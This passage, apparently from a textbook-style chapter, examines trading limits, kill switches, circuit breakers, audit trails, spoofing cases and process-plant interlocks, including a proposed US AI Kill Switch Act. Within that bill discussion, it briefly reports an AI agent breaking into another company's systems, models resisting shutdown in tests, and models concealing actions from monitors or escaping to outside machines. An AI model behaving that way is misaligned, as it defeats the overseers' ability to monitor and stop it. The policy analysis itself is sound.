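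Trading stopped on 23 March on the orders of the head of the CIO. The bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion on 10 May. According to the SEC, the losses kept growing as the bank tried to reduce its risk. They eventually reached at least $6.2 billion. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan conceded that the CIO's judgment, execution and escalation had been poor.

The CIO had no limit specifically on the size of this portfolio. As with Amaranth, the positions had become so large relative to the market that selling them was very expensive. VaR normally estimates losses from ordinary price movements and does not show how far a trader's own sales would move the price. A cap on the number of contracts is cruder, because positions of equal size can carry very different risks, but the traders could not have raised it by changing a spreadsheet.

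### Competition, incentives or poor models

Firms may loosen limits because their rivals would otherwise take their business, as in the two-firm game. Competition between exchanges fits part of the Amaranth story, since ICE got the trades when NYMEX enforced a limit. In February 2007 NYMEX began to require traders who wanted exemptions from its expiry limit to disclose their large positions elsewhere, and the subcommittee warned that such demands might drive more trading to other markets. NYMEX therefore had a commercial reason to be lenient, but the subcommittee did not show that this was why it raised Amaranth's levels. NYMEX's rules allowed the increases, and because it could see only its own exchange, Amaranth's positions looked smaller than they were.

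Competition explains little of what happened at JPMorgan. Its Chief Investment Office traded with the bank's own money and had no customers who could have left for a bank with looser limits. JPMorgan also did not expect outsiders to pay for its losses, as a small firm with few assets might. As a firm, it had good reason to keep limits that protected its capital.

Poor modelling explains more, but not everything. The spreadsheet error affected VaR, while the CIO was also breaching limits that did not depend on the new model. If staff had simply trusted a faulty number, those breaches should have led them to question it, but they questioned the less convenient measures instead. The timing is also suspicious, since the new model arrived in the same month as the VaR breach and brought reported VaR back under the limit.

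Internal incentives fit these facts better. Cutting the portfolio would have meant accepting losses immediately, while a higher limit or a measure that showed less risk let the traders wait for prices to recover. The model's designer worked with the traders, and the people who approved exceptions had similar jobs to those requesting them, at a more senior level. Shareholders bore most of the eventual loss. The bank later recovered pay from some of those involved and halved Dimon's pay for 2012, but these penalties came too late to affect the decisions.

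The economist Kregel (2013) puts more weight on size. He argues that either regulators need much more detail about how banks hedge their balance sheets, or the US should repeal the 1999 law that led to banks too big to manage or regulate. Size probably made it easier for JPMorgan's CIO to escape attention. But Knight Capital was a far smaller firm, and it also let a position grow long after the position had passed an internal limit. At both firms, a breach gave staff information but did not block the next trade.

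Better disclosure to regulators would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, since JPMorgan's own managers already had reports of the breaches. A bank could make its limits harder to loosen by giving an independent risk department sole power to change them and the model used to measure risk. It could also run an old and a new model side by side for some months and apply the stricter result. Under that rule, the CIO's VaR would have stayed at $132 million in January 2012, and somebody would have had to decide openly whether to allow it.

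## Kill switches and circuit breakers

At JPMorgan, breaching a limit led to reports and arguments, but the traders could keep trading. A kill switch stops the trading, and a *circuit breaker* stops trading in a security or a whole market when prices move too far.

| What stops | Who or what triggers it | Threshold | Waiting orders | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | The firm's staff or an automatic throttle | The firm chooses it | The firm can cancel them | A designated employee switches it on again |
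| One firm | The firm or an exchange | The firm's judgment or a limit on exposure | The firm or exchange cancels them | The firm or exchange allows new orders |
| One US stock | The exchanges' systems | Price stuck at the edge of a band for 15 seconds | Traders can cancel them or leave them for the reopening | An auction, normally after five minutes |
| The whole US stock market | The exchanges' systems | S&P 500 index down 7%, 13% or 20% | Traders can cancel them or leave them for the reopening | Auctions after 15 minutes, or trading the next day |

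None of these devices reverses completed trades, so traders keep whatever positions they have built up.

### Stopping one program or one firm

The EU standard RTS 6 requires controls on both individual programs and whole firms. A throttle disables a strategy after too many repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on. The firm must also have a *kill functionality*, the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including its clients', on any or all trading venues. To cancel one program's orders without stopping everything else, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order.

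RTS 6 does not specify a loss or price movement at which a firm must use this power, so somebody at the firm has to decide. They should not wait until they are certain. Suppose that a needless stop would cost $200,000 in lost business, while a faulty program would lose another $10 million during the minute it takes to investigate. If p is the probability of a fault, it is better to stop at once when

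p × $10 million > (1 − p) × $200,000,

which is true for any p above about 2%. An employee may still hesitate, because colleagues will notice a false alarm but may never know how much a correct stop saved. RTS 6 gives some protection against this by requiring compliance staff to have access to the kill functionality or constant contact with somebody who does. The decision then does not rest only with the traders.

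A firm's own switch may fail along with the rest of its systems. EU trading venues must therefore be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and cannot do so itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. US exchanges also offer kill switches. Some let a firm, or the broker that settles its trades, set an exposure limit at which the exchange automatically cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones. On Nasdaq's options exchanges, a firm that has used the switch must ask exchange staff to readmit it. An exchange's switch still works when the firm's computers fail, but it can stop only the orders sent to that exchange.

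### Price bands and market-wide halts

In 2013 US exchanges began applying price bands to individual stocks under a scheme called limit up–limit down. The bands are based on a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, large companies' shares can trade up to 5% above or below this average, and most smaller companies' shares up to 10%. If the average for a large company is $40, no exchange may execute a trade below $38 or above $42. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $38 and stays there for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading everywhere for five minutes. It then holds an auction that matches orders at a single price.

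The 15 seconds give buyers time to return after a momentary gap. The band moves with the average price, so it blocks sudden jumps but allows slow declines. A stock that falls 3% every five minutes could lose about 31% in an hour without reaching its band.

Market-wide halts instead depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, has fallen from its close on the previous day. A fall of 7% or 13% stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, but each of these halts can happen only once a day and not after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 5,000, the thresholds for the next day would be 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

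These halts are automatic, so nobody can hesitate or give in to pressure from traders. But they trigger in the same way whether prices fall because of a faulty program or because of bad news that justifies lower prices.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US shares had already fallen on 6 May 2010 because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the CFTC and SEC staff report *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the company's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands, it would sell about 900. High-frequency traders were rapidly passing contracts back and forth, which increased volume without bringing in lasting buyers. The program's design used volume as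 a measure of how much the market could absorb, so it sold faster.

By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the regulators' totals for fundamental traders, who want to hold a position rather than trade in and out of it. The sellers had sold about 80,000 contracts net, 13 times their level in the same minutes of the previous three days. The buyers had bought about 50,000, which was 10 times their level in those minutes but still 30,000 fewer than the sellers had sold.

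At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Its Stop Logic mechanism does this when a chain of *stop orders*, which become active when the price reaches a chosen level, would push the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders could enter or cancel orders, but no orders could be executed. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-Mini soon began to recover, followed by SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index.

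The mutual fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, after prices had started to rise. It sold more contracts after the pause than before it, so a shortage of buyers probably did more damage than the size of the sale.

In slides for a joint meeting with the CFTC that May, the SEC (2010) also dated the rebound from the pause. This is good evidence that a short interruption can help, but buyers might have returned at those low prices anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds could be too short after a major news event. Trading programs can replace missing orders within seconds, but people need longer to work out what news means for prices.

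The pause applied only to the futures, and individual shares continued to crash. Many trading firms had their own automatic stops, which suspended their programs when prices moved abnormally so that staff could check the data and the firm's risk. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed many buyers at the same time. Some sell orders were then filled at *stub quotes*, absurd prices that dealers had posted only because they had to quote something. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

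Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that differences between exchanges worsened the disruption. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price moved sharply, but orders could still go to other exchanges, which might have had fewer buyers. Bart Chilton, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, called for more standardised "deep breath mechanisms". The later price bands fit this description because they pause a stock on every exchange at once.

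A market-wide halt already existed in 2010, but it required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, and a 10% fall could not trigger it after 2:30 p.m. The Dow fell by just over 9%. The S&P 500 lost more than 8% at its lowest point, so today's 7% threshold would have triggered a halt.

### August 2015 and March 2020

On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, US exchanges paused trading in 471 securities a total of 1,278 times. Many of the securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many shares had not started trading or were paused, so dealers could neither value the baskets reliably nor hedge their trades. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell 26%, though the index fell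 only about 5%.

The 5% figure was misleading because the index used the previous day's prices for shares that had not yet opened. SPY, which was trading, fell nearly 8%. The market-wide halt did not begin because it depended on this out-of-date index.

In March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread, the market-wide halt began four times, always at the 7% threshold.

| Date | Start of halt | S&P 500's fall at the close |
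|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which it had halted. Investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, and no pause could change that, so the halts are better judged by whether trading was orderly when it resumed. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market and recommended keeping the thresholds. Its members had helped to design the system, so their conclusion is not independent, but the index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of these days.

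### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

The prospect of a halt may encourage the selling that the halt is supposed to interrupt. Suppose an investor needs cash today and the market is down 6%. If she sees a 30% chance of a halt, and expects that being unable to sell during it would cost her 4% of her holding, she gains by selling now, even for up to 1.2% less. If many investors do this, they push the market towards the threshold that triggers a halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

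*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in a theoretical model that traders may bring their orders forward in this way, making prices more volatile and a halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which investors who have borrowed to buy shares cut their holdings as a halt approaches because they will not be able to adjust them once trading stops.

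The evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied price movements within the day on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which then allowed shares to rise or fall by at most 7% a day. Prices clearly accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak, which gives little support to the fear that halts cause panic selling.

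*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) compares Nasdaq trading pauses under the rules introduced after the flash crash with similar price movements that did not trigger a pause. Traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. Pauses helped prices reflect new information, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased afterwards.

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. On 7 January, the fall reached 7% within about two minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. Regulators suspended the scheme after four trading days. Bad news may explain part of the fall, but setting the second threshold so close to the first probably made the rush to sell worse, because investors who saw the market reopen at −5% knew they might have only minutes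 before it closed. The first two US thresholds are six percentage points apart, which leaves more room for trading after a halt.

### When stopping is unsafe

A kill switch helps only if the system is safe once stopped. Engineers can often design a plant to shut down safely, but a trading firm may have no safe state to stop in. Suppose a program buys $500 million of shares and is about to sell futures to offset the risk. If a kill switch stops it between the two steps, the firm holds the shares without protection and loses $10 million if the market falls by 2%. An automatic stop on Knight Capital's router would still have left the firm owning whatever it had bought by then.

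A firm can block trades that increase a position while allowing those that reduce it. This requires the system to know the firm's total position, which may be what has gone wrong. The firm can also hand control to a simpler program or to people who sell the position gradually. Both options are slower than stopping all trading at once, and the firm needs to prepare them before an emergency.

A market-wide halt shifts some of the risk to people who did nothing wrong. An investor may have to pay a lender today but be unable to sell her shares until trading resumes. A short halt limits this harm, which is a reason to end halts automatically unless the market has fallen very far.

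Shutting down an AI agent can leave its work half-finished. If an agent has cancelled a customer's insurance but not yet bought the new policy, shutting it down leaves her uninsured. Developers could make agents complete such pairs of actions together or record how to undo them. Shutting down a model that thousands of businesses use is harder, because they may all simultaneously lose a service they depend on.

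### A market-wide guardrail for AI agents

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that it was probably unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything AI agents do. The Star's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) presented this as a change, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. Breeden said trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but thought this could change quickly.

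She was particularly concerned that agents at different firms might respond to the same trigger in the same way. Limits at each firm may not prevent this. If 50 firms each allow their agents to sell $25 million of a share, the agents can together sell $1.25 billion without breaking any limit. If the firms then switch off their agents, they may also remove the buyers, as happened in 2010.

Breeden therefore asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She raised this as a question for research and did not propose a rule or a threshold. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulated markets to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

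Existing US trading halts respond to price moves, whatever their cause, so they would also stop a crash in US shares started by AI agents. A new guardrail would add more in markets that lack such halts, or if it could detect herding before prices collapsed. Detecting herding that early would be much harder, because similar trades may be a reasonable response to the same news.

Breeden also raised the possibility of letting one institution take over another's basic functions if a bank's core systems are disrupted, as Ukrainian banks can under a programme launched in 2022. She was discussing cyberattacks, but the same preparation would make it safer to shut down a faulty AI system that a bank relied on.

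### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into another company's systems. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models from answering requests, cut off users, and shut the models down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take such steps in an emergency. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry out the order itself, so officials could not shut down a model directly.

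The bill covers an AI system if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department would update these definitions every year.

An emergency order requires the department to find that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any one of the following would qualify:

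- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- its unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last condition is very broad. An agent that attacked a power grid would meet it, but so might one that changed a minor safety setting without permission. To address this, the bill requires the response to be proportionate and directs the department to consider a graduated scheme, in which companies might slow a model down, disable one capability, or switch to an earlier version before shutting the model down completely.

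Unlike a 15-minute market halt, an order has no fixed end, and the bill sets no test that a model must pass before it can restart. The company can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. These rules make it hard to delay a necessary shutdown, but they also mean that a mistaken shutdown could easily last a week.

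Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the average daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its AI, but about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. A very large company might find it cheaper to pay than to stop, although the government could also ask a court to intervene.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* reported on 26 November 2026 that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found support for mandatory kill switches in both parties, but warned that divided government made the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

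#### Who should decide

Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require advanced models to have a kill switch, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. His fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy rejected Paul's alternative, a committee to study the risks, because it could cause further delay. The Senate did not vote on the bill's merits, but Kennedy told Fox News, in *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), that he saw "no appetite" for AI regulation among Senate Republicans.

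A company can usually detect a fault in its own model and act on it faster than a government department can. But the company loses revenue by stopping the model, while others may bear most of the harm if it keeps running. The House bill reduces that conflict of interest but adds delay. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and the department would then have to consult two other parts of government before issuing an order. The government's power is therefore useful mainly against a company that refuses to act. To stop a fast-moving fault, the company would still need its own switch and staff with permission to use it.

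#### What happens to users

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of how businesses would keep operating if the government halted a model they rely on. The House bill partly addresses this. The department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and could require companies to be able to move users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version helps only if it doesn't have the same fault, and a backup must be able to handle all the users moved to it at once. Customers with critical services would be safer if they also tested a substitute from another supplier.

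#### Which systems a switch would reach

Paul feared that Kennedy's bill would reach too far, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds largely avoid this problem. But the bill may not reach far enough, because its definition of a covered incident excludes "structured testing". The incident two days before the bill's introduction began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so a company might not have to report the kind of accident that prompted the bill.

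A switch may also fail to stop every copy of a model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers. If someone has copied a model to machines outside the developer's control, cutting off the developer's customers does not stop that copy. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that some models have acted against shutdown in tests. A reliable switch therefore has to cut off computing power or network access through controls the model cannot change.

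## Post-trade surveillance

A trader can break the law even if each of his orders passes every automatic check. In *spoofing*, he places orders that he intends to cancel, so that other traders see a false sign of supply or demand and the price moves in his favour. A pre-trade control can test an order's size and price, but not whether the trader wants it to execute. Regulators and exchanges therefore look for spoofing afterwards, by comparing the orders a trader cancelled with the trades he made.

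Post-trade surveillance needs a record of each order from entry to execution or cancellation. The firms that keep these records need to synchronise their clocks so that investigators can tell which event came first. Investigators also need to be able to link orders that the same customer sent through different brokers. Software then searches the records for suspicious patterns, people check whether there is an innocent explanation, and a regulator or court punishes any proven offence.

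### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is the main US record of trading in shares and listed options. Regulators previously had to combine data from several incomplete systems, which was slow and caused errors. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the CAT, but they did not report it complete until July 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

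Suppose a fund sends its broker an order for 10,000 shares. The broker sends 6,000 to one exchange, which executes them, and 4,000 to another, where the fund cancels them. The broker reports receiving the order and sending each part. Each exchange reports receiving its part and then executing or canceling it. Each report shares an identifier with the next, so the CAT can link them into a single history.

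Firms report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade, and the CAT completes its first checks by noon. Firms then correct their errors, and regulators get the final linked records six days after the trade. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two brokers' clocks can differ by up to 100 milliseconds. The fastest trading systems respond in less than a millisecond, so the timestamps may not show which of two customers at different brokers acted first.

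The CAT gives each customer an anonymous code that is the same at every broker. The original plan also required names and addresses, but the SEC dropped these requirements in stages, the last in January 2026, to protect privacy. An investigator who finds a suspicious pattern now has to ask the broker who the customer is.

In the 2016 plan, the CAT was expected to take in 58 billion records a day. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. The SEC had predicted running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million. Cloud computing cost $135 million in 2024, according to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026). That is less than a dollar per million events, so the high cost comes from the number of events.

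The exchanges and FINRA pay a third of the CAT's cost, the brokers who execute purchases pay a third, and the brokers who execute sales pay the rest. A federal court struck down an earlier version of this arrangement in July 2025, and the current one lets the CAT bill brokers only until the end of March 2028. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* points out that the SEC recovers this money through fees on exchanges, which are likely to pass them on to brokers and investors.

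#### What the SEC cut

The SEC has also made the CAT cheaper by reducing what it must do. In September 2025 the SEC ended the daily production of provisional linked records, which regulators used to get the day after a trade. *Declawing The CAT* (Brady, 2025) lists other changes, including permission to delete data after five years instead of six. In March 2026 the SEC shortened this to three years and allowed an extra day for the final records. It estimated that the March measures would save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget (Newsfile, *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs*, 2026).

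The SEC refused to let the CAT stop adding late reports to its order histories. It decided that saving another $1.5 million to $2 million did not justify the risk to the data's quality, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs* explains.

Ending the daily provisional records seems reasonable. It saves $2 million to $3 million a year, and regulators can still request them for a particular day at a cost of about $8,000 to $12,000. They could do this more than 160 times a year before the requests cost more than the saving. Deleting data after three years is riskier, because investigations of spoofing can take much longer than that.

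### Navinder Sarao

Navinder Sarao traded E-Mini S&P 500 futures from his home in London. The CAT does not cover futures, but the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had its own records of his orders.

Traders in the E-Mini can see the total size of the orders at the ten best prices on each side of the market. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes how Sarao exploited this. His program typically placed four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps above the lowest offer. Other traders could see them, but buyers would take the cheaper offers first. The program moved the orders as the market moved and eventually cancelled more than 99% of them.

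Many traders and programs treat a surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price is about to fall, so they sell too. Sarao would sell contracts while his program was pushing the price down and buy them back slightly lower. When he switched the program off, he would buy contracts and sell them slightly higher as the price recovered. The smallest price step was worth $12.50 per contract, so buying back 1,000 contracts one step lower earned him $12,500. On 12 days that the CFTC analysed as examples, he made an average of about $530,000 a day.

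One of those days was 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash. For more than two hours, Sarao's orders made up 20% to 29% of all E-Mini sell orders on the exchange, according to BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*. At 1:40 p.m. Chicago time, just before the steepest part of the fall, he stopped the program that placed them, but he placed other spoof orders until about 1:45. He probably helped weaken the market, though the mutual fund company's huge sale and the shortage of buyers would have been dangerous even without him.

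The exchange had questioned Sarao long before his arrest. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent LaBerta (2015) describes the exchange's contacts with Sarao and the e-mails in which Sarao ordered his software.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2009 | CME asks Sarao about orders he entered and cancelled before the market opened |
| June 2009 | Sarao asks for software that cancels an order "if the market gets close" |
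| April 2010 | The period of manipulation in the CFTC's case begins |
| 6 May 2010 | CME writes to him that it expects traders to enter such orders in good faith |
| 16 July 2011 | An explicit US ban on spoofing takes effect |
| 11 February 2015 | LaBerta swears the criminal complaint |
| 17 April 2015 | The CFTC files its own complaint under seal |
| 21 April 2015 | Police arrest Sarao in London |

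Almost six years passed between his request for the software and his arrest. He traded on at least 800 days in the period covered by the CFTC's case and made about $40 million, an average of up to $50,000 per trading day. Some of this may have come from lawful trading, but he made all of it after CME first contacted him.

Exchanges in the US and Europe noticed in 2009 and 2010 that he was cancelling large orders, long before anybody stopped him. He admitted this but falsely claimed to do it by hand. After CME's letter of May 2010, he told his broker that he had phoned the exchange "and told em to kiss my ass". He kept trading, using four brokers in turn.

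The law may explain part of the delay. Manipulation was already illegal, but investigators had no explicit ban on spoofing to use before July 2011. They also had to show what he intended, since honest traders cancel orders too. The order records alone could not establish his intent, but his e-mails described a program designed to avoid trades. Records from one of his brokers also showed that he used this program for over 99% of the layered orders and rarely for anything else.

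The investigation reportedly began with a tip from another trader who had studied the orders from the day of the crash. Under the CAT's new three-year rule, the operator could have deleted those orders in May 2013, almost two years before the arrest. An investigator could have used them after that only by saving a copy before they were deleted.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC's settlement required him to pay more than $38 million and permanently banned him from trading, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*.

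### JPMorgan's 2020 settlement

Sarao worked alone, but spoofing can also last for years inside a large bank with its own surveillance staff. In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million because traders on its precious metals and US Treasury desks had placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders between 2008 and 2016. The settlement came about 12 years after the first of these orders.

The CFTC found that JPMorgan had failed to stop the traders despite alerts from its own surveillance system, questions from CME and the CFTC, and an internal complaint. The CFTC itself had closed a five-year investigation of the silver market in 2013 without bringing charges, although JPMorgan's traders were spoofing silver futures during the investigation.

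In both cases, people received warnings years before the misconduct ended. Better records would have helped less than a rule that somebody must follow up repeated alerts about the same trader and restrict his trading if he can't explain them.

### False alarms

Following up alerts is expensive because most of them may be false. Exchanges and brokers seldom publish their error rates, so the evidence comes largely from academic tests. *Detecting Stock Market Manipulation Using Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Golmohammadi, Zaiane and Díaz, 2014) tested several machine-learning methods on samples that included shares manipulated in 2003. The best method detected 89% of the manipulated samples and cleared 83% of the others.

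Because manipulation is rare, a method with these error rates would produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a regulator applies one to 100,000 daily trading records, of which 100 involve manipulation. It will detect 89 of the 100, but it will also flag 17% of the other 99,900 records, or 16,983. Only one alert in 192 will be correct. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, staff will spend almost 4,300 hours on them, more than two people can work in a year.

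The regulator does better to combine several signs than to raise the threshold for an alert, because a higher threshold would miss more offenders. A high cancellation rate means little by itself, because fast traders who offer to buy and sell all day also cancel most of their orders. Besides having a high cancellation rate, Sarao placed many orders for 200 to 900 contracts, compared with an average of seven in a sample of the market's orders, and he profited from trades that his cancelled orders made more favourable.

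The pattern was much easier to find once investigators suspected the trader. LaBerta reports that analysts examined almost 400 of his trading days and found layered orders on about 63% of them. They were searching one trader's records for a known technique, so false alarms were a much smaller problem than in a search of the whole market.

Machine learning can find combinations of warning signs that nobody has written into a rule, but it needs reliable examples to learn from. Proven cases come only from offenders whom regulators have caught. If the training data labels everybody else as innocent, it will mislabel undetected spoofers, and the program may learn to ignore their methods. Machine learning also does little to establish intent, which investigators usually have to prove from messages and interviews.

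### When misconduct pays

Surveillance can prevent misconduct by making traders afraid of punishment. Let G be the gain from an offence, p the chance that regulators catch the offender, and F everything he then has to pay, including the return of his gain. If he cares only about average profit, the offence pays unless

p × F > G.

If a trader gains $1 million from a violation and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter him. It must be higher if he expects to pay it years later. If he values money 10% less for each year he waits, a penalty due in six years must exceed about $37.6 million.

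Actual sanctions are often much smaller multiples of the gain. JPMorgan's $920 million included $172 million of *disgorgement*, the surrender of illegal profits. If that was its whole gain, it paid a little over five times what it had made, which would deter a bank only if it expected more than a 19% chance of being caught. Sarao had to surrender about $12.9 million in profits and pay a penalty of twice that amount. The total was three times his profits, which would deter a trader only if he expected more than a 33% chance of being caught.

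These calculations leave out other consequences. A permanent trading ban takes away future income, and many people fear prison more than a fine. Someone who spoofs for years is also much more likely to be caught than someone who does it once. A 0.1% chance of detection each day becomes about 55% over 800 days.

As with liability, raising a fine beyond what the offender can pay has no effect. At a 5% chance of detection, a firm with assets of $5 million expects to lose at most $250,000, so an offence that gains $1 million is still profitable if the firm risks nothing else. Fines alone would deter it only if regulators raised the chance of detection above 20%. Regulators can also require firms to hold more capital or insurance, ban the people responsible, or prosecute them. Sarao reportedly lost most of his profits in fraudulent investment schemes, so a larger fine might not have collected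 any more money.

A large company can usually pay, but the people who broke the rules may not bear the cost. JPMorgan's shareholders paid for its settlement, while traders could have earned bonuses from the illegal profits. Prosecuting individuals helps, though it can take even longer. In 2023 a court sentenced the former head of JPMorgan's precious metals desk to a year and a day in prison, 15 years after the spoofing began.

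### What an audit can undo

Exchanges can cancel trades at prices that are clearly wrong, but they have to act quickly, before the buyers and sellers make further trades that depend on them. They also need a clear threshold for cancelling, since a trader who got a good price will want to keep it. After Knight Capital's accident in 2012, the exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved at least 30%. Knight had to bear its losses on the rest.

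Cancelling trades can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose that during the flash crash a trader bought 1,000 shares at $35 that had just traded at $100, and resold them at $70. The exchange cancels his purchase, because it was more than 60% below the earlier price, but not his sale, which was only 30% below. He now has to buy 1,000 shares to deliver to his buyer. If the price has returned to $100, he loses $30,000. Traders who fear this may refuse to buy during a crash, when buyers are most needed. Exchanges can reduce the danger by publishing the thresholds in advance, and price bands prevent many of the trades that exchanges would otherwise cancel.

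Cancelling trades is much less useful against spoofing, because investigators usually find it after people have bought and sold the same contracts many times. Courts and regulators can instead take the offender's profits and sometimes compensate victims. JPMorgan's settlement included $312 million for victims. But the offender's profit can be much smaller than the harm. A spoofer who gains $12,500 by pushing the price down one step also lowers the price for everybody else who sells at that moment. If those sellers sell 10,000 contracts, together they lose $125,000, and the buyers who gain from it may not know that anything was wrong.

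## Safety interlocks in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants depend mainly on limits that act before harm occurs, because an explosion cannot be undone in the way a court can take a spoofer's profits years later. Much of their auditing checks that these limits still work. The most important are *safety interlocks*, devices separate from the normal controller that force a plant into a safe state when it reaches a limit, for example by closing a feed valve or cutting off a furnace's fuel.

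### Layers of protection

For example, a tank might receive flammable liquid from a pipeline. The normal controller measures the level and adjusts a valve to keep it near 50%. If the level rises to 80%, an alarm sounds, and an operator should find out why and act. At 90%, the interlock closes the inlet valve without human approval. If that fails too, a relief valve releases excess pressure, ideally to a flare that burns the vapour, and a wall around the tank, called a *bund*, holds any spilled liquid.

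The 80% and 90% figures come from the tank's *safe operating limits*, the range of pressure, temperature, level and similar quantities within which it may run. Engineers find the point at which harm would begin, such as the level at which the tank overflows, and set the interlock far enough below that point to allow for measurement errors and the time the valve takes to close. They should also write down what happens outside the limits and how to get back inside them.

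The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board cites an industry ranking of safeguards by reliability in its 2007 report on an explosion at Texas City. Passive safeguards, such as storing less of a dangerous substance, rank highest. Automatic shutdowns come next, and procedures come last because they depend on people making the right decision in time, perhaps while tired or busy with something else.

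### From sensor to valve

Suppose the tank has three level sensors that serve only the interlock. A trip might go as follows:

1. The liquid reaches 90%. Two sensors detect this, but the third is faulty and reads 60%.
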